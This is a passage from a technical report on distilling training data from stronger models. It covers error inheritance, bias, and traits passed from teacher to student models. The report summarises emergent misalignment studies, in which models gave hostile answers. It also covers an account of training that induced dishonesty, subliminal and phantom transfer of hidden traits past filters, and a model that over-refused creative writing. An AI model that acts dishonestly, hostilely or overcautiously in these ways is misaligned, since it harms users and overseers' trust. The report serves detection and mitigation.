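Like any filter that favours familiar text, these rules may discard the specialist content the dataset is meant to teach, such as the kidney limit in answer B. Jin and colleagues argue similarly that keeping only reasoning steps to which the student model assigns high probability removes the teacher's least obvious and most valuable steps. They therefore measure the loss on a restated question rather than on the solution. In their test, the loss on the opening of the solution did not predict which teacher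 was best.

The danger is greater when nobody has checked the answers. Automatic checks can remove wrong results in mathematics, but they are rarely available for medical and legal advice, where a common mistake is often more familiar to the model than the correct answer. For example, nitrofurantoin is a standard drug for urinary infections, so a small model may well assign it a higher probability than fosfomycin, even for a patient whose poor kidney function rules it out.

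None of these studies tested whether selection by familiarity removes specialist facts. A builder could test this without training a model. Experts would go through a few hundred answers and mark the facts that the starting model gets wrong when asked. The builder would then count how many of those facts remain after selection by familiarity and how many remain after a random selection of the same size.

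### Correctness first, then fit

For a specialised dataset, the evidence supports making these decisions in order:

1. Rule out teachers whose terms or licences forbid the intended use.
2. Have the remaining teachers answer a few hundred questions from the field, and let experts or gold labels decide which ones are accurate enough. General leaderboards are a poor substitute.
3. For each important question, list the facts a good answer must contain, and discard answers that are wrong or leave one out.
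4. Only then consider fit. For short answers from one teacher, GRAPE's rule is cheap and reasonable. For long reasoning from several teachers, local step scoring is better, with a separate check for early mistakes.
5. Train the student on about 1,000 pairs from each of the two or three best teachers, and compare the results on new questions from the field, including some that need written answers.

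The trial in the last step takes little compute compared with generating the full dataset from the wrong teacher. Vitabile and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU-hours to generate their data and only about 100 for supervised fine-tuning. If the trial shows no clear difference, the builder can choose the teacher that made fewer errors in the second step, even if the student model assigns its wording a lower probability.

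## How the stronger model's factual errors reach the smaller model

The smaller model can learn the stronger model's false statements directly from the training answers. It can also learn to make up names, dates and figures, even when every training answer is true. A small project on study-abroad advice shows signs of both.

### An adviser trained on unchecked answers

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations between students and an adviser. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote all 2,676 conversations in 2024. A program filled question templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding, and Gemini wrote answers that had headings and ended with a list of action steps.

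Five scripts then checked the conversations for format, duplicates, repetition, balance of topics and length, but none checked facts. Every conversation had the right format and there were no duplicates, yet some questions had no sensible answer, such as how to enter a master's programme in data science at Harvard Medical School, which has no such programme.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Hosen compared the trained student with the starting model on 50 prompts held back from training.

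| Measure | Starting model | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by a blind model judge | 46% | 18% |
| Judge's score for accuracy, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.74 |
| Judge's score for helpfulness, out of 3 | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| Similarity in meaning to Gemini's answers (BERTScore) | 0.098 | 0.161 |

The judge, a Claude model, called the other 36% ties. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 23 wins to 9 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The last row shows the opposite result because Gemini also wrote the reference answers, so a student scores higher for sounding like Gemini. A builder who looked only at that score would have concluded that the training had worked. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes the general risk that a student can keep getting closer to its teacher while its error against the truth stops falling.

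The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 prompts, and the starting model scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four on which the student confidently stated something false and the starting model did not. The training data contained errors of a similar kind.

| Subject | Trained student | Starting model | Training data |
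|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare in Australia | International students can join the public scheme, Medicare, after six months | They cannot, and must buy student health cover | They may be able to join after 12 months |
| "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford | Explains how to apply | Stanford has no such degree | Explains how to enter a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford, which uses a different title |
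| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Lists named scholarships that do not seem to exist | Such scholarships are uncommon | Offers Commonwealth scholarships to Brazilians, although Brazil is not a member |
| Admission to Harvard Medical School | Requires the GRE, a general graduate test | Requires the MCAT, the medical school test | Invents requirements for the non-existent data science programme |

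The smaller model's healthcare error closely matches the stronger model's. It gave a different waiting period but repeated the false idea that a long enough stay brings eligibility. A reader who believed this might drop compulsory insurance and breach a visa condition. The two Harvard errors are much less alike, because one was inventing requirements for an imaginary programme and the other was naming the wrong test.

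Hosen also had a model judge score 40 random training answers, checking disputed claims against outside sources. Eleven answers (28%) contained a clear factual error, and including less certain cases raises the count to 16 (40%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

The study has serious limits. It rests on one training run, and the same family of judge models rated both the students and the training answers. No person rated the answers, and Gemini 1.0 Pro is a weak teacher by current standards. Most importantly, the study lacks a second student trained in the same way on verified answers, so it can't separate the effect of the false answers from the effect of training on this kind of answer, whether true or false. Hosen reasonably concludes that the data are enough to explain the errors and names this comparison as the next step.

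### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

Errors in a dataset do most harm when they agree with each other. Suppose *N* training answers all depend on one fact, and *n*ₐ of them give the version *a*. The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these shares:

$$P(a) = \frac{n_a}{N}$$

A dataset might contain 100 answers about the length of a treatment, of which 40 correctly give three days and 60 are wrong. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over six other lengths, the smaller model learns to give each of those lengths a probability of 10%, and three days remains its most probable answer. If all 60 give five days, five days becomes its most probable answer.

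Scattered errors cancel only partly, even in this favourable case. A student that picks its words at random according to their probabilities will still give a wrong length 60% of the time. A specialised dataset may also mention a rare drug interaction only once, and if that mention is wrong, the dataset has no correct ones to offset it.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the difference between random and systematic errors by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the figure was 48.8%, so the model had no preference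 for the truth. Smaller models had no preference in either case. A false rule of a different design produced a slight preference for the truth. The effect is modest, and these models are far smaller than the student models in this literature.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a study of addition, found much greater tolerance of errors. Its models still performed well when up to 80% of the new training answers were random errors, although a model's own mistakes did more harm than random ones at the same overall accuracy. But errors in addition are unusually easy to overcome, because a model can learn the rule from the correct examples and the wrong answers don't fit it. This doesn't work for facts such as drug doses, since the correct doses of forty drugs don't help a model work out the dose of another.

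*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compared student models trained on a teacher model's translations with models of the same size trained on the original data. The students smoothed out more of the noise in low-quality material, but they also invented content more often.

In the study-abroad data, the template repeated the same error across different universities and degrees, with answers that treated nonexistent programmes as real. The smaller model could learn to do this without remembering any particular university, which would explain why it invented an application route for Stanford after training on one for Oxford.

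### Stating details the student does not know

The scholarship error may have a different cause. When a training answer names an obscure scholarship, the student can lower its loss either by memorising the name or by learning to answer scholarship questions with confident lists of names. Only the second carries over to new questions, and the student can learn it as easily from a true list as from a false one. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence for this: a fine-tuned model responds to an unfamiliar question by imitating the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its training data.

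In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained LLaMA models on ChatGPT's conversations with the public. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's, and the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions about Wikipedia subjects fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of that fall may have occurred because the model gave chatty answers on a test that expects a few words.

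In a more encouraging but less often cited result from the same paper, training the model on 6,000 short factual pairs resembling the test raised its score from 17 to 22. Later work supports this finding, since well-targeted datasets such as Fully Open Meditron improve small models. The warning about style still applies, because the study-abroad student model also became less accurate as its answers moved closer to its teacher's.

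Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated the effect of true but unfamiliar facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2 each of a large set of factual questions 170 times and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned these facts slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did. A simple formula fitted the results well:

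$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the dataset made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned so far. In a dataset with half of each, accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. In the most extreme case, a model trained to the end on unknown facts alone correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had originally answered reliably. The harm also spread to other types of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

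Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model learns to answer without knowing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the damage but found a different main cause. In its experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 15 points of accuracy on facts it had known. The team then taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Its accuracy on real cities fell by 10.3 points when the invented places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", but by only 2.1 points when they had random codes instead. A habit of guessing can't explain this gap, because both versions train the model to state unfamiliar facts. Learning facts about the new names apparently overwrites what the model knew about similar ones. Specialised datasets may be more vulnerable because drug names and case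 names also often resemble each other, but the team did not test such datasets.

This does not rule out learned guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions the model could answer before training. Becker and colleagues provide better evidence on questions the model could not answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three versions of a general instruction dataset. The versions had the same prompts and 302 refusals, and differed only in whether the model already knew the facts in the remaining answers. They then asked each trained model for 500 biographies.

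| Known facts among the factual claims in training | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia, when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Training on unknown facts almost eliminated refusals, although the training data for all three versions contained the same number of refusal examples. A mix in which half the facts were unknown did about as much damage as unknown facts alone, so the harm here was not linear. Both explanations probably apply, one to facts the student forgets and the other to facts it never had.

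Overconfidence can also come from the teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students inherit it and invent facts, mostly in answer to questions of pure knowledge. Some of a student's errors, however, can come from its own initial training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that this training would produce errors even on error-free text. If a fifth of all birthdays appear only once in that text, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A builder therefore has to check which errors the student already made before learning from the teacher.

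### How many wrong answers survive review

For a dataset of *N* pairs with an error rate *e*, reviewers who read every pair and catch a share *c* of the errors leave

$$N \times e \times (1-c)$$

wrong answers. With 50,000 pairs, an error rate of 10% and reviewers who catch 60%, the teacher writes 5,000 wrong answers and 2,000 remain. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | Wrong answers before review | Wrong answers after review |
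|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pairs, 10% wrong, 60% caught | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 25,000 pairs | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 5% wrong | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 28% wrong, as in Hosen's stricter count | 14,000 | 5,600 |
| 80% caught | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| One third caught, as by the physicians who checked patient messages | 5,000 | 3,333 |
| Reviewers read only 5,000 of the pairs | 5,000 | 4,700 |

Halving the dataset halves the number of wrong answers but leaves their share at 4%. A teacher with half the error rate helps, though perhaps by less than the table suggests, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be more plausible and reviewers would catch fewer of them. The last row matters most for large projects, where auditing a small sample measures the errors but removes few of them.

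The total number of errors also doesn't distinguish scattered errors from repeated ones. Two thousand unrelated errors will do less harm than ten misconceptions that each appear 200 times. When a reviewer finds a false claim, the builder should search the whole dataset for other answers that contain it and correct them too. This takes little work and removes the errors that the smaller model is most likely to learn.

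Published error rates vary too widely to use in the formula for a new project, so a builder has to measure the rate for the chosen teacher and field. In *DR.EHR* (Zhao, Ying and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama listed diseases, procedures and drugs relevant to passages of hospital notes, and a medical trainee judged 85% of 831 terms valid. The errors mostly had no clear pattern, which makes them less dangerous, but listing terms is also easier than writing advice. Error rates range from 5% to 40% across this study, the study-abroad data and *DS2-Instruct*, where 95% of medical exam answers were judged valid. These figures are for teachers released by 2024, and a leading model of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes on common questions.

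### How many errors a student can tolerate

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested how much incorrect training data a model can tolerate. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in health, law, finance and programming, with 10% to 90% of the examples correct. In health, law and finance, performance rose sharply as the correct share increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. The paper contradicts itself about data that is 10 to 25% incorrect, the range that matters most to builders. The abstract says these amounts "dramatically degrade domain performance", while the results section calls their effect insignificant.

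The experiment could not have settled the question anyway. The team never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data, and used the original GPT-4o as the 100% point on its graphs. Any loss at 90% correct could therefore come from the fine-tuning and not from the errors. GPT-4o is also far larger than the students in this literature, and it already answered 97 to 100% of the health, law and finance questions acceptably, so it had little to learn from the correct examples. (The paper also measured wider changes in behaviour, a subject of the next section.)

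This work does not establish a safe error rate. Even a tolerable average error rate would be of limited use, because a smaller model that does well overall can still repeat one dangerous error every time the subject comes up.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Grounding the stronger model's answers in source documents makes them more likely to be true. The best evidence is the Korean legal experiment, where extracting the law first made the student far more accurate. But grounded answers inherit the biases and gaps of the source collection, as Apartsin and Aperstein point out. Even when the answers are true, training on them can make learned guessing worse. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on answers written with retrieved documents became less factual than one trained on answers written without them, probably because the documents introduced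 facts the model did not know.

Modest evidence supports checking an answer claim by claim. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of preparing the same training answers and again asked for 500 biographies.

| Training answers | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the starting model, unchecked | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
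| Written by the starting model, claims checked against Wikipedia | 37.8% | 2,453 | 14 |
| The same, with longer first drafts | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Written by people, without claims the starting model could not recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Checking against Wikipedia raised the share of supported claims by 3.8 points but halved their number, because the answers became shorter. Longer drafts recovered some of the loss. Removing what the starting model could not recall worked much better, but the resulting model refused half the biographies. The filter in the hospital-summary experiment kept more of the benefit of training, probably because the student could use facts in the patient's notes instead of having to remember them.

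Teaching the smaller model to say "I don't know" reliably reduces its errors, but it also reduces its correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which the model knew the answers to half the questions, and replaced the answers to the other half with "I don't know". The trained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas before it had got 43.0% of all questions right. Out of 100 questions, correct answers therefore fell from 43 to 36 and wrong ones from 57 to 22. This tradeoff suits a medical or visa adviser, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one. The builder has to attach "I don't know" to questions the starting model fails, which means asking it each question several times. The training can also make a model refuse too much. Becker and colleagues found that their most cautious model declined 30 of 541 ordinary requests,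 most of them for creative writing.

Two changes to training can protect what the student already knows. Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when performance on separate test questions peaked, which made unknown facts nearly harmless, but the model had learned few of them by then. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss of known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. LoRA, which many builders use anyway, gave little protection. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) still describes a trade-off between new and existing knowledge in medicine, law and finance. None of these methods corrects a false training answer, and a student that learns new facts better will presumably learn false ones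 better too.

If the system retrieves a source document for each question, the smaller model doesn't have to rely on facts it learned in training. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval better suited to new facts than fine-tuning, and Hosen recommends it for the study-abroad adviser, but neither tested it. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which includes a literature search, offers only indirect support for the approach. The smaller model also has to learn to base its answers on the document. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing training answers that departed from their retrieved text made a model more faithful to its sources.

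Builders who plan to use retrieval should therefore include the source passage in the training prompts, along with some examples where the passage does not contain the answer and the correct reply says so. Retrieval suits material that changes, such as visa rules and drug guidance, because an institution can replace an outdated document in an afternoon, while a smaller model that has memorised last year's rule has to be retrained.

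## How biases and unintended traits are passed on

Bias is harder to catch than a wrong dose, which a reviewer can check against a guideline, because every answer in a dataset can be acceptable while the dataset as a whole favours one group. Reviewers can't notice some traits by reading the data, so a builder can usually find them only by testing the trained student model.

### Social and cultural bias

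In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "bias inheritance" to mean the passing of bias from generated training data into a model. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write biased text, then trained the same model on a mixture of that text and human data, with the generated text making up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the mixture. Because there was no separate teacher, the experiment shows how a model reinforces its own biases, not how it takes on another model's.

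The generated text contained six types of bias. It either presented a group in a biased context or compared groups directly. Either way, the bias was explicit about one characteristic, explicit about several at once, or implicit, as when only a person's name suggests their background. The team trained the model on 3,600 examples for gender and 2,833 for culture, and tested it on ten tasks.

| Task | Effect of adding biased text |
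|---|---|
| Identifying a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, but usually more so for men |
| Recommending whom to hire | More Spanish candidates, fewer Arabic ones |
| Detecting prejudice, such as misogyny | Worse, and increasingly so as the biased share grew |
| Classification less closely tied to the bias | Generally better with 10 or 20% biased text |
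| Writing stories | More negative adjectives for Arabic culture at 20 and 50% |

The improvement on less closely related tasks can mislead builders, because anyone who tested only those tasks would conclude that the extra data had helped.

The harm also grew over several rounds of training on data that was half generated text, as accuracy fell for both sexes and the gap in recommended salaries widened. A builder who uses one student model to write the next one's training data runs the same risk.

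The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In a larger test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier fairness training had made it favour under-represented groups. Counting the men and women in the generated text is also an unreliable check for bias. When the prompts did not mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in most professions, including software engineering, yet accuracy for women still fell.

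The team tried three remedies. The first was a warning before each generated text that it might contain bias, which worked best for gender bias and simple tasks. The second replaced words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder, which helped mainly when only 5% of the data was biased. The third added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{human}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{generated}}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

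Here *φ*(*x*, *y*) is the model's internal vector for a question and its answer. The term is small when human and generated pairs have similar vectors on average. The term worked well for classification and when only a small share of the text was generated. No remedy worked in every case, so a builder has to test the chosen remedy on the student's actual task.

In medicine, bias can enter through the choice of patients. Zack and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024 that GPT-4's invented patient cases exaggerated real differences in who gets which disease. Nearly all its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, were Black. A doctor reading one of these cases would find nothing wrong with it, but a student model trained on hundreds might be slower to suggest sarcoidosis in a white patient. Fully Open Meditron's new exam questions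 are also skewed, with mostly adult patients.

It is safer to have a program choose each patient's age, sex and background from real figures before the teacher writes the case, much as Patient-Zero did to add variety.

### Broad changes from narrow data

A dataset about one subject can change how a student model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o did not. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

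The effect depended on what the answers implied about the assistant. Training on the same code did not cause the effect when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to act like an assistant that would secretly harm its users.

Training on bad medical advice has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained open models on harmful advice about health, finance or extreme sports. Up to 40% of their answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

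Emergent misalignment seems to require a large share of bad answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers and found that misalignment began when roughly 25 to 75% were incorrect, depending on the field. Ouyang and colleagues, whose GPT-4o experiment is described in the previous section, similarly report that 10 to 25% incorrect data did not damage the model's moral alignment.

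Most datasets with expert review should fall below that range, although the study-abroad answers, 28% of which had clear errors, would not. Those errors were accidental, whereas the researchers in these experiments produced wrong answers on purpose. Accidental errors may well be less harmful, because they don't consistently suggest a malicious assistant.

The OpenAI team also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. Another remedy is a penalty that keeps the student's output probabilities close to those of the original model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that Soligo and colleagues used such a penalty to confine the misbehaviour to the field of the training data.

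### Traits that the data never mention

An expert who read enough of the data could in principle have found the problems described so far, but a student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining replies often named the owl as its favourite animal.

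Skills can be passed on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A student with the same starting model, trained on those answers, improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 points when both models used a more limited form of LoRA. A control student trained on the starting model's own answers did not improve.

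The phantom transfer experiment is closer still to how builders make instruction datasets. Draganov and colleagues told a teacher to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer Alpaca instructions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject, with the help of a model judge that had been told what to look for. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Later work found subtle traces of it in those answers, and Feng and colleagues report that readers and model judges can often identify these traces.

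Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often the teacher began a list of numbers with each number, then filled new lists at random with the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, these lists passed on 40 to 92% as much of the teacher's preference as its real lists did. In OLMo models, the figure was 5 to 36%. Part of the signal is thus a slight tendency to use some numbers more than others, spread over thousands of examples, which no reader could spot.

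### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why the effect should depend on a shared starting model. In simplified form, suppose the teacher was made from that model by a small change Δ_T to its weights. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix that describes how the outputs for a text *x* respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about *J*(*x*)Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

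$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the texts are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers also moves it towards the weights that make the teacher favour owls. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix doesn't match the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

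The argument covers only one small step and does not show how far the student moves. But it fits the first experiments, summarised on Anthropic's research blog. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

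In 2026 researchers disagreed about whether subliminal learning is a general property of training or occurs only with one method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number lists, using LoRA matrices of different ranks (the rank is the number of columns in *B*, 16 in the example at the start of the report). Transfer was strongest at medium ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

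The transfer of a preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student model trained on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The starting model's rate was 8.9%.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed a mechanism. They calculated how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal vectors *h* on average:

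$$v_{\mathrm{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait prompt},\, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt},\, x)\right]$$

Adding this vector to an untrained model made it behave as if it had received the instruction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Training shifted the student's internal vectors in almost the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour. This also explains why some traits fail to transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector did not change the untrained model's answers, and students did not acquire those preferences.

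The two explanations are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also observed subliminal learning only with LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the trained matrices was enough to produce most of the effect at low ranks.

Feng and colleagues showed that LoRA is not necessary for the effect. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng's team chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained with rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect without LoRA in a much smaller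 model.

LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much more likely at the dataset sizes most builders use, but it is not the cause. In Feng's experiments, penalties that keep weight changes small also strengthened the transfer of hidden traits. Using such a penalty to hold a student close to its starting model can protect existing knowledge and contain emergent misalignment, but a builder can't assume that it also blocks hidden traits.

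### Teachers and students from different families

Traits can also pass between models that don't share a starting model. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students on number lists from teachers that were more or less closely related to them. They counted a student as affected if it preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in preference among them |
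|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect does occur between model families, but it is usually weak. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after training so long that the students' general language ability suffered. In larger models, Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different starting models. In *Beyond Owls*, a Nemotron student learned nothing about counting letters from its Qwen teacher (9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for the control).

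If the teacher and student come from different families, the builder therefore has little reason to worry about signals hidden in apparently meaningless patterns. Meaningful text can still carry traits between families. Phantom transfer has worked this way, presumably because the answers keep faint traces of the teacher's opinion that any model can learn, and ordinary biases in content and tone can pass just as easily. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text also carries more risk. In Tang's experiments, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

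Whether the teacher and student share a brand name matters less than whether they came from the same checkpoint, meaning the exact same set of weights. Two sizes of one model usually start from different weights, and models sold under different names may start from the same ones. This can conflict with the advice to look first for a teacher closely related to the student, because a related model with a similar writing style may also share the student's starting weights. If the teacher comes from a reputable source, the better fit probably outweighs the risk of passing on unintended traits. If someone unknown has fine-tuned the teacher, it is safer to use a teacher built from a different starting model than the student's.

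### The business training that Anthropic removed

Unintended traits also appear in commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that part of the training of the previous version, Opus 4.7, inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. This part focused on business skills and on resisting hostile agents, and Anthropic left it out of Opus 4.8.

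After the removal, Opus 4.8 no longer showed its predecessor's misaligned behaviour in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated retail business. But the removal also made it worse at business, because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

Anthropic discusses the case under the heading "training environments". The term normally means simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives rewards for the outcome, so this was probably reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning on written answers. Rewards for good deals could plausibly teach a model to bluff. The case is therefore indirect evidence for instruction datasets, but it is still relevant to them because it shows that training for a legitimate skill can damage honesty and that even a leading developer did not prevent this.

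Machine learning experts are not good at predicting such effects from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found that researchers correctly predicted a dataset's side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

### What reading can detect and what to test

A doctor or lawyer who reads a sample can spot harmful advice, an insulting tone or an openly prejudiced answer. A program can find skews in who appears in the data by counting patients, places or outcomes across the whole dataset. Neither method detects a signal spread over thousands of harmless answers or shows how the student model will behave outside its field.

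| Problem | What a check of the data can find | Test of the trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Social or cultural bias | Open prejudice by reading, skewed numbers by counting | Pairs of questions that differ only in the person's sex, age or background |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful answers, if they are common enough to appear in the sample | Open questions outside the field, including requests for harmful help |
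| Dishonesty | False or misleading answers, but not how the habit will spread | Questions with false premises or missing documents, and tasks the student cannot complete |
| Subliminal traits | Usually nothing, though faint traces may be visible in ordinary text | Direct questions about preferences and everyday requests such as stories |

For the first test, a builder might ask what to do about chest pain in a 54-year-old man, then ask the same question about a woman. An expert has to judge whether any difference in the answers is medically justified. The starting model should answer the same questions for comparison.

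A builder can separate the teacher's influence from the general effects of fine-tuning by training a second student in the same way on the same questions, but with answers from the starting model. If only the first student has changed, the teacher's answers are the likely cause. *Beyond Owls* used this comparison, which requires only one more training run.

Tests for hidden traits need to be broad. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that in 678 of 900 cases another trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green. Direct questions alone can also mislead. Some of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Nief's students changed with the system prompt,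 so the tests should be run both with the finished product's system prompt and without one.

Finding rare problems takes thousands of questions. Few small projects can write that many, but they can use Petri, a free testing tool in which a model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports results from 346 Petri scenarios for each model.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a way to search the dataset itself for hidden traits. Their method looks for the system prompt *s* under which the untrained student would most probably have written the dataset's answers:

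$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log P_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

If a hidden instruction influenced the teacher, the best *s* should resemble it. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the method produced a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. It sometimes did so even when the student had not picked up the preference, so a positive result is a reason to test the student, not proof of harm. The method was less reliable when the researchers had changed the teacher's internal vectors instead of giving it an instruction.

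When a test reveals an unwanted change, the builder can remove one part of the dataset at a time and retrain, as the Meditron team did. Training a small student four or five times costs far less than having experts reread the data for something they may not be able to see.

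## How to test whether the dataset improved the smaller model

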